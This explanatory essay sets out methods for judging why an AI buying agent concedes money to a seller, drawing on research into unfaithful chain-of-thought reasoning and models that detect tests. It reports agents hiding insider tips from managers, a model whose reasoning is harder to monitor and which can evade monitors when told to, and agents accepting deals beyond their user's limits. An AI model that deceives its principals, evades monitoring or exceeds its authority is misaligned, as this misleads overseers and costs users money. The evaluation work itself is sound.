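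The agent's honesty may depend on whether the user could find out anyway. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a simulated trading agent had profited from an inside tip, and its manager asked whether it had received any inside information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With positively worded questions, these differences were 59 and 25 points, but with negatively worded ones they were only 8 and 1.

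The evaluator should collect reports written for a user who will read the transcript and for one who won't. It should also ask about the price in more than one way, such as "Could you have paid less?" and "Was $900 the lowest price available?" An agent that admits the concession only to the user who can check has failed the other user, whatever its reasons for paying $900. But if the agent wasn't asked for a detailed report, it may have left the concession out only to be brief.

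### Does written reasoning reveal the real causes?

Many models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest caution in relying on it, even though it looks like better evidence than an explanation written after the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions that included hints to the answer. The models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar rationalisation without planted hints, including models that changed their facts between versions of a question to support a biased answer.

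In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers predicted a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to justify that answer. An agent could similarly decide to accept $900 and then write a paragraph about the rent to justify the decision.

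*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work indicating that reasoning text tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Valuing a car deal with ten terms probably requires written steps, but accepting $900 for a bicycle doesn't. The text may therefore be a better guide to the agent's calculations than to its motives. Even accurate reasoning can have little influence on the result, as it did for Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiators.

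*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that contains the relevant information from reasoning the model actually uses. With an open model, the evaluator can test this by editing the reasoning. If the agent has written that the seller is behind on the rent, the evaluator can delete that sentence and let the model continue from there, but must leave the seller's own message about the rent in the conversation. If the offer doesn't change, it didn't depend on the deleted sentence, although the rent may still have influenced it directly through the seller's message.

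Reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

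The evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. So there is no particular reason to think Astra would hide a soft concession. But an evaluator learns less from finding nothing discreditable in Astra's reasoning than from finding nothing discreditable in Sol's. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

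### When a language model reads the transcripts

Reading a thousand transcripts is tedious, so evaluators often give the job to another language model. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example of such a judge going wrong. Two judges checked whether an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database, and both confirmed that all 200 had arrived. But one, which had also received a false warning from a supposed expert, scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it.

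An agent's closing message about fairness could mislead a judge in the same way, so the evaluator should remove it before asking the judge to classify the concession. Judges also tend to prefer eloquent answers to accurate ones, according to research cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), and this bias would favour agents that concede gracefully. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the many defects that a model judge missed in the conversations of agents handling real transactions.

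Using several judges is only a limited safeguard, because they may all make the same mistake when they call a concession principled. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

It is better to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. The evaluator can build transcripts in which the cause of the concession is known. For example, a program can concede by a fixed rule while a language model adds kind words about the rent. If the judge calls a fraction f of these concessions principled, f is its false-positive rate. If it recognises a fraction t of the concessions that really did depend on need, then

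corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

If f = 0.3 and t = 0.8, and the judge labels 40% of an agent's concessions as principled, the true rate is only 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method that also allows for a judge being less accurate on some kinds of transcript, which may well include warm conversations.

A judge is probably more dependable when it can answer the question from the transcript alone. Pan and colleagues used one to look for false statements about the negotiation, which is much easier than identifying a motive.

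### When the agent notices the test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may be kinder than usual and may tailor its explanations to the evaluator. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

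Searching an agent's reasoning for the word "test" can't rule out that the agent suspects it is being tested. In earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, models without extended reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behavior didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it covered differed between tests and real use.

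Noticing a test does not always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

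To measure how much an agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects its concessions, the evaluator can write two versions of the same negotiation, one with the tidy details of a test and the other with the typos and digressions of a real sale. The agent's model then rates how realistic a sample of each seems, mixed with real negotiations. The real negotiations should come from the same model if possible, because Li and colleagues found that ratings depended on which model wrote the transcript. If the agent pays $900 in the version it finds artificial and $740 in the one it finds realistic, it was probably generous mostly because it thought it was being tested.

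### The internal causes of giving

A model's internal activity may be harder to tailor to an audience than its explanation. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model played the dictator game, in which it chose how much of $100 to give away and answered with a single whole number.

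The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in a single word. One began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". The model gave away 49.1% of the money when the prompt said "generous", 22.1% when it said "selfish", and 46.4% when it included neither word.

A language model processes text in layers, 32 of them in this case, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Many ideas are mixed together in that list. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the list down into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues took the list of numbers, h, at the end of each prompt and calculated the difference

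δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).

They then scored every feature by how closely its direction, d, lined up with that difference:

A = δ · d.

A feature gets a large positive or negative score if it accounts for much of the gap between the two prompts. To avoid relying on one wording, the researchers repeated this with eight other pairs that changed the sum of money, the phrasing or the adjectives, such as by using "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that scored strongly in the same direction in all nine pairs, and selected the top 2,048, or 0.024% of the total. Most were in the middle layers.

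Next, they sorted the features by the kinds of task that activated them. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review was positive. They labelled another 328 "System 2" because these were relatively more active in mathematics and logic problems. The researchers don't claim that the model has two ways of thinking, as people are sometimes said to have.

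To test whether the features caused the giving, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but replaced the features' activity with the values recorded under the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the System 2 features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing the System 1 features reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing the same number of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points. The reverse swap increased giving under the "selfish" prompt.

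Finally, they combined the differences in the System 1 and System 2 features into a single vector, f, and added it to the model's activity while it answered the neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α moved the model towards an even split, and a negative α moved it towards giving nothing.

The same vector also changed the model's behavior outside the original dictator game. It changed giving when each dollar became 25 cents or $4 for the recipient, contributions in a public-goods game, and offers in an ultimatum game. In a trust game, an investor sends money, which triples before it reaches a recipient who may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. The vector had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles that involved no other person.

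Zhang and colleagues did not test haggling, an agent acting for a user, or a larger model. An evaluator would need to find and test the features again in the model that runs the negotiator.

### Generosity, submission or a word

A feature can increase giving without representing generosity. In this study, the word "generous" raised giving by only 2.7 points above the neutral prompt, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. So the features may have more to do with following an instruction to be selfish than with caring about the other player.

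The features could also represent the word "generous" and its associations. The synonyms make it less likely that the features respond to one exact word, and the vector worked with a prompt that contained none of these adjectives. But adding the vector may make the model act as if it had read one of them. An evaluator could test this by looking for the features in a story about someone giving away a coat that never uses such words, and in a recipe that calls for a generous pinch of salt. A feature for giving should be active only in the story.

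A submissive player should accept a worse offer in the ultimatum game, but adding the vector raised the minimum the model would accept, which counts against submission. The higher minimum doesn't fit simple generosity very well either, since rejecting a low offer leaves the other player with nothing.

A preference for even splits would explain both results, and some of the features made words such as "split", "equal" and "50" more likely. A tendency to write larger numbers would also explain them, because a larger number meant more giving or a higher minimum in each of these games. The three puzzles are some evidence against this second explanation, but they have definite right answers, which may be harder to shift than a choice about money. It would be more convincing to ask the model how much it would keep, because a feature for generosity should then make the number smaller.

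Making gifts cheaper, as in the menus of finished deals, can also show whether the model writes "50" out of habit. If each dollar given is worth $4 to the recipient, a model that prefers equality should move towards giving $20, which leaves both players with $80, while a model that halves by habit should still give $50.

A more direct way to separate generosity from submission could be to have the other player insist that the model keep all the money. A submissive model would then give less, while a generous one would not have that reason to.

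For the bicycle agent, the decisive test is to suppress the feature during the negotiation. Suppose the agent normally pays $80 more when a charity confirms the seller's need and $50 more when the seller is only charming. If suppressing the feature removes the $80 but leaves the $50, the feature is related to need. If it removes both, the feature probably represents a general softness towards the other side. The evaluator should also check that the agent can still do arithmetic, since suppressing a feature that is active in mathematics problems could change the price by impairing its calculations.

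Internal evidence can also help test the agent's explanation. Atkinson and colleagues gave models extra training, then measured which parts of it affected the models' choices and which affected their descriptions of their preferences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in models that described their preferences accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. If an agent's talk of fairness depends on quite different parts of its training from its offers, the agent is probably not reporting why it made those offers. So far, this method has worked only on preferences that researchers trained into a model.

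### How much weight to give this evidence

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be principled or sycophantic. If 90% of principled agents and 60% of sycophantic ones would say they wanted a fair outcome, hearing this raises the probability that the agent is principled from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose that removing the rent from the story lowers the price for 80% of principled agents and 10% of sycophantic ones. Seeing the price fall would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence is realistic, because a sycophantic agent can easily say it wanted a fair outcome.

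Evaluators should give more weight to reasons that make the agent look bad than to reasons that make it look good. If the agent writes that the user will never notice the extra $200, it is less likely to be trying to impress anyone, though the evaluator should still check whether it behaves differently when the user will see the transcript. A stated reason can also count against the agent if it fails a test, for example by justifying a price the agent never paid. A reason that passes these tests is credible, but mainly because the agent's behaviour has confirmed it.

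Evidence from a model's internals could eventually be stronger than behavioural evidence, especially for agents that recognise tests. It also bears more directly on moral worth, which depends on the agent's motives. At present it is mostly available for open models or to a model's own developer, and the label given to an internal feature is only a hypothesis until someone has ruled out other explanations in that model. If a feature labelled "generosity" is active but the agent pays charming sellers more than needy ones, the evaluator should rely on the prices rather than the label.

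## A worked diagnosis of four agents that pay the same price

Suppose four agents each buy the second-hand bicycle for the same user and pay an average of $900. As before, the user would pay up to $1,000 and the seller would accept $600. All the agents' prices below are invented to illustrate how the tests work together and are not evidence about real agents.

In the ordinary sale, the seller is friendly and says she is behind on the rent, and a housing charity's note in the agent's documents confirms it. A program sets her offers by fixed rules, and every negotiation ends in a sale. The evaluator then changes one thing at a time:

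- The instructions tell the agent to get the best honest deal for its user.
- Nobody benefits from a higher price, because the seller receives $600 whatever happens and the evaluator cancels the rest.
- The seller says the same things, but the charity's note shows that her rent is fully paid.
- The seller is just as friendly but says only that she no longer cycles, and there is no note.

| Agent | Ordinary sale | Best honest deal | Nobody benefits | Claim contradicted | Friendly, no claim |
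|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bargainer | $900 | $890 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Eager to please | $900 | $740 | $890 | $900 | $890 |
| Credulous | $900 | $780 | $730 | $900 | $730 |
| Responsive to real need | $900 | $730 | $730 | $740 | $740 |

At $900 the user's share of the $400 surplus is 0.25, and at $740 it is 260/400, or 0.65.

### Reading the prices

The weak bargainer saves only $10 when told to do its best. Other agents got the same program down to $730, so this agent couldn't reach a price that was available. Kindness, gullibility and a wish to please can together explain only about $10 of what it conceded. It also pays $900 whether or not there is anyone to help, which fits weak bargaining. A badly worded instruction could also produce the $890, so before settling on this diagnosis, the evaluator should brief the agent as an attentive user would and try again.

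The eager agent can bargain, because it pays $740 when told to bargain. But it pays $890 when nobody receives the extra money, so concern for the seller explains at most $10 of the $900. The seller's claim about rent makes almost no difference either, because the agent pays $900 when the note contradicts the claim and $890 when the seller doesn't mention rent.

The remaining explanations are a wish to please, carelessness, and the habit of treating any price under $1,000 as a success. The seller is friendly in all five conditions, so these prices can't distinguish between them. The evaluator needs one more condition, with a curt seller who says only that she no longer cycles. If the price falls to about $750, the seller's friendliness was costing the user money, but if it stays near $890, the agent concedes whether or not the seller is friendly.

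The credulous agent pays $780 when told to do its best and $730 when nobody benefits. An agent that conceded out of habit would still have conceded when nobody benefited, so this one apparently pays more to help someone. It pays only $730 to a friendly seller who claims no hardship, so friendliness alone doesn't explain the higher price. But it still pays $900 when its own documents show that the seller's rent is paid. The claim of hardship therefore raises the price just as much when the agent has evidence against it.

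The credulous agent pays $780 when told to do its best, but $730 to the same program when nobody mentions rent. The seller's story about rent seems to have kept the price $50 higher even when the agent was told to do its best. The agent's avoidable loss is therefore about $170, not the $120 that the best-effort test gave.

The responsive agent pays $730 both when told to do its best and when nobody benefits, which rules out inability, habit and a simple wish to please. When the note contradicts the seller's claim to need the money, the price falls to $740 even though the seller is as warm as before and uses the same words, so credulity can't explain the drop. The agent also pays $740 to an honest seller who never claims to need the money, which suggests that the lower price isn't a punishment for lying.

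These five prices alone don't establish that the responsive agent's concession is principled. The evaluator should also check that it pays about $900 to a curt seller whose need the charity confirms, and that it treats Daniel and Dmitri alike. The price should also depend on the size of the need. The agent has a reason to stop at $900 if that is what the seller needs for the rent, according to the note, but it should stop at around $820 if the note gives that figure instead.

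### The order of the tests

The best-effort comparison should come first because it shows how much the agent could have saved. If that was only $10, there is little point in investigating why the agent gave it away. The test in which nobody benefits should come next, since an agent that pays just as much in it is not conceding for the seller's sake. Only an agent that pays less in that test needs the remaining two, one in which the seller's claim is contradicted and one in which the seller is friendly but makes no claim.

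Testing all four agents in all five conditions, with 98 runs per agent in each condition, takes 1,960 negotiations. Stopping after the best-effort test for the weak bargainer and after the "nobody benefits" test for the eager agent reduces the total to 1,470. When runs cost little, it may be better to complete every condition anyway, because later conditions can expose a mistake in earlier ones, as they did for the credulous agent.

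### Why equal concern does not explain the $900

An agent that cares equally about both people's dollars has no preference among the prices, and one that wants a fair division would probably pay $800. A standard way for two parties to divide a surplus is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that this splits the surplus evenly when each side's gain depends directly on the price and neither gains anything without a deal. For the bicycle, the product is 200 × 200 = 40,000 at $800 and 100 × 300 = 30,000 at $900.

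So the responsive agent must give extra weight to need. It bargains a seller who isn't in need down to $740, and it would have no reason to do that if it normally cared about sellers as much as its user, so its ordinary counterparty weight, w, must be below 0.5. For it to pay a needy seller more, it must count a dollar in her hands, before applying w, as worth more than (1 − w)/w times a dollar in the user's. If w is 0.4, that is 1.5 times. We can't work out w or the extra weight the agent gives to need from the prices alone.

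### How many runs the evaluator needs

The evaluator has to decide in advance how small a difference would matter. Suppose it is 0.10 in the user's share, or $40. *Statistical primer*, a guide to calculating sample sizes, gives the number of runs needed in each condition to compare two averages as

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the share from run to run, and Δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.960. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, z₂ is 0.842. If σ is 0.25, then

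n = 2 × 0.25² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 98.

This standard deviation equals $100, which is more cautious than the $80 assumed earlier. With $80, about 63 runs would be enough. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. With $100, detecting a difference of $20 would take about 393 runs per condition. But an evaluator who tests only for large differences may miss smaller real ones. In Microsoft's marketplace tests, the largest improvement from telling an agent to press for its user was 0.12.

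Comparing the ordinary sale with four other conditions creates four chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement to about 140 runs. The correction matters for small differences. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing language models, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant after correction. The large differences in the bicycle table would remain significant. With 98 runs, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about $14, so a drop of $120 is more than eight standard errors.

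Ninety-eight runs of one story also show only how the agent handles that story. It is better to write many different sales, with bicycles, sofas and cameras, and run each one in every condition. The evaluator can then compare conditions within each sale, which is the paired analysis that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) assumes in its sample-size formula. If half of the variation in the user's share comes from differences between sales, 49 sales are enough.

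### Three mandates for the responsive agent

Even if the responsive agent passes the remaining checks, it may not have had the authority to spend the user's money on the seller's rent. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way.

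If the user had asked only for the lowest price, paying $900 would plainly have been unauthorised, however great the seller's need. The best-effort condition comes close to testing this mandate. The responsive agent paid $730 in that condition, so it seems to set its generosity aside when its user asks it to, which counts in its favour. The credulous agent paid $780 under the same instruction, $50 more than it needed to.

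A request for "a fair price" is harder to interpret. If similar bicycles sell for $900, the agent paid the going rate and stayed within its mandate. It might even have treated other sellers unfairly by paying them $740. If similar bicycles sell for $750, most users would probably say $750 was the fair price and the other $150 was a gift. Some people think fairness depends on what each side can afford, and an agent that knew its user agreed could reasonably pay more. Otherwise, the agent should tell the user about the rent and ask.

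The most common case is probably that the user says nothing either way, as in "Buy me that bicycle, up to $1,000". Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced by the legal textbook site Open Casebook, authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. One of the casebook's examples is whether someone told to fix the brakes may open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. Paying an extra $170 strays less from the instruction, but it wasn't necessary for getting the bicycle, which the agent could have bought for $730.

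Anthropic likewise asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life and purview. So if the mandate doesn't address the concession, the responsive agent isn't authorised to make it, even if it is principled.

A user can avoid the problem by setting two limits, as in Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The agent may accept offers up to the first limit on its own, must ask before accepting anything between the two, and may never exceed the second. With limits of $750 and $1,000, an agent that paid $900 without asking would have exceeded its authority, and the evaluator could tell from the log without knowing its motives. Liu's models accepted such a deal or shared a protected document without approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Adding a software check on binding steps to one model removed nearly all its unauthorised agreements.

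The evaluator should also check which mandate was in force when the agent agreed. In 30% of Liu's situations, the simulated user tightened the limit during the negotiation. After such a change, 13% of the models' agreements satisfied only the old limit.

### When several causes are at work

Real agents are unlikely to fit these four patterns neatly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) suggests that the same habits can lead an agent to reveal information too early, accommodate the other side too much, and prefer a bad agreement to none.

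Suppose a fifth agent pays $900 in the ordinary sale, $800 when told to do its best, $840 when nobody benefits, $870 when the note contradicts the claim and $840 when a friendly seller makes no claim. Since other agents paid $730, the user lost $170, which the evaluator can divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the loss | Amount | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| $900 to $870 | $30 | Evidence of real need |
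| $870 to $840 | $30 | A claim of need, even when contradicted |
| $840 to $800 | $40 | Carelessness, habit or a wish to please |
| $800 to $730 | $70 | Weak bargaining |

The division is approximate because the causes can affect one another. For example, a sympathetic story might make an agent more careless. The amounts are also uncertain. With 98 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the $30 that depends on evidence runs from about $2 to $58. The evaluator can therefore say that real need probably had some influence, but that most of the loss had other causes.

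An average can also hide two kinds of behaviour. An agent that paid $1,000 in about 60% of runs and $740 in the rest would average close to $900, but it would be helping some sellers generously and others with the same need not at all. The evaluator should check the spread of individual prices before deciding that the agent treats like cases alike.

### When the results are inconclusive

If a test finds no significant difference, there may still be one that the test was too small to detect. In Project Deal, for example, an item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when an Opus agent offered it, but Anthropic's p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This result doesn't show that the model made no difference to the chance of a sale.

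*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a way to show that an effect is too small to matter. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference that would matter, such as $40, and tests whether the true difference lies between −$40 and +$40. At the 5% level, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval fits between those bounds. The weak bargainer saved $10 more when told to do its best. With 98 runs per condition, the interval is about −$14 to $34, so the evaluator can conclude that any effect of the instruction was too small to matter. With only 20 runs per condition, the interval would be about −$42 to $62, and the result would be inconclusive.

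More runs won't help if the agent doubts that any of the sellers are real. The eager agent, for example, might still care about sellers it believed were real.

If the doubt remains, "undetermined" is a good verdict, and the user can still act on the other findings. For example, if an agent pays $900 by default and $740 when told to do its best, its user can give it that instruction without knowing why the prices differ.

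### What a wrong verdict costs

If an evaluator mistakes the eager agent's concessions for kindness, the agent's users will keep losing about $160 on every comparable purchase, and sellers may learn to exploit the agent. The developer may also train later models to behave the same way. The money won't reliably go to people in need, since the agent pays friendly sellers about the same whatever their circumstances.

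If the evaluator mistakes the responsive agent's concern for incompetence, the developer may try to train that concern out, when having the agent ask first would have been enough. Training for profit can make agents less honest, and it can also reduce what the two sides gain together. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyer and seller together, the two became so aggressive that their combined gains fell below those of the untrained agents.

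Mistaking one kind of failure for another leads to the wrong repair. The weak bargainer needs a better model or better training. Adding one sentence to the eager agent's instructions saves its user $160, so paying for a stronger model would be wasteful. The credulous agent already bargains well but needs to check claims against its documents.

How sure the evaluator should be before calling an agent principled depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that wrongly calling an agent principled does three times as much harm as wrongly calling it a failure. If p is the probability that the agent is principled, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) from calling it principled and p from calling it a failure, so calling it principled is the better choice only if p is above 75%. A user who has set money aside to help sellers might weigh the two mistakes differently from one who is short of money.

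### What the evaluation report should state

Before an evaluator calls an agent's generosity ethical, the report should state:

- The mandate in the user's exact words, any later changes, and why it did or didn't permit the concession.
- Both reservation prices, the user's share of surplus, the best honest result and the number of failed negotiations.
- The number of runs in each condition, the average price, the spread and the confidence intervals.
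- Which changes affected the price and which didn't, including any results that count against the verdict.
- How much of the loss each explanation could account for, and how much remains unexplained.
- Whether the agent lied to the seller or the user, and whether it told the user that a lower price had been available.
- The model, the instructions and the counterparty used in the tests.

The report should describe the counterparty because it can change the price considerably. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the items may also have differed. A program that ignores what the agent writes, like the seller in the bicycle tests, also can't take advantage of an agent that reveals its user's limit. Liu's models revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In an experiment with two of the models, adding one sentence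 that revealed the limit cut the agent's share of the achievable gain by about 0.3 in negotiations where it would otherwise have kept the limit secret and reached a deal. Liu's simulated counterparty exploited these disclosures more heavily than current language models usually do, but the report should at least include how often the agent made them.

An evaluator who changes any definitions or planned comparisons after seeing the results should say so in the report. Liu revised some of the benchmark's definitions after inspecting early results, and reported that the original definitions would have lowered no model's success rate by more than 5.9 points.

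If the responsive agent with a silent mandate passed the remaining checks, the verdict might read: "The agent paid $900 for a bicycle it could have bought for $730. It conceded about $160 of the difference because of documented evidence that the seller was behind on her rent. The concession was principled, but the user had not authorised it, and the agent could have asked."
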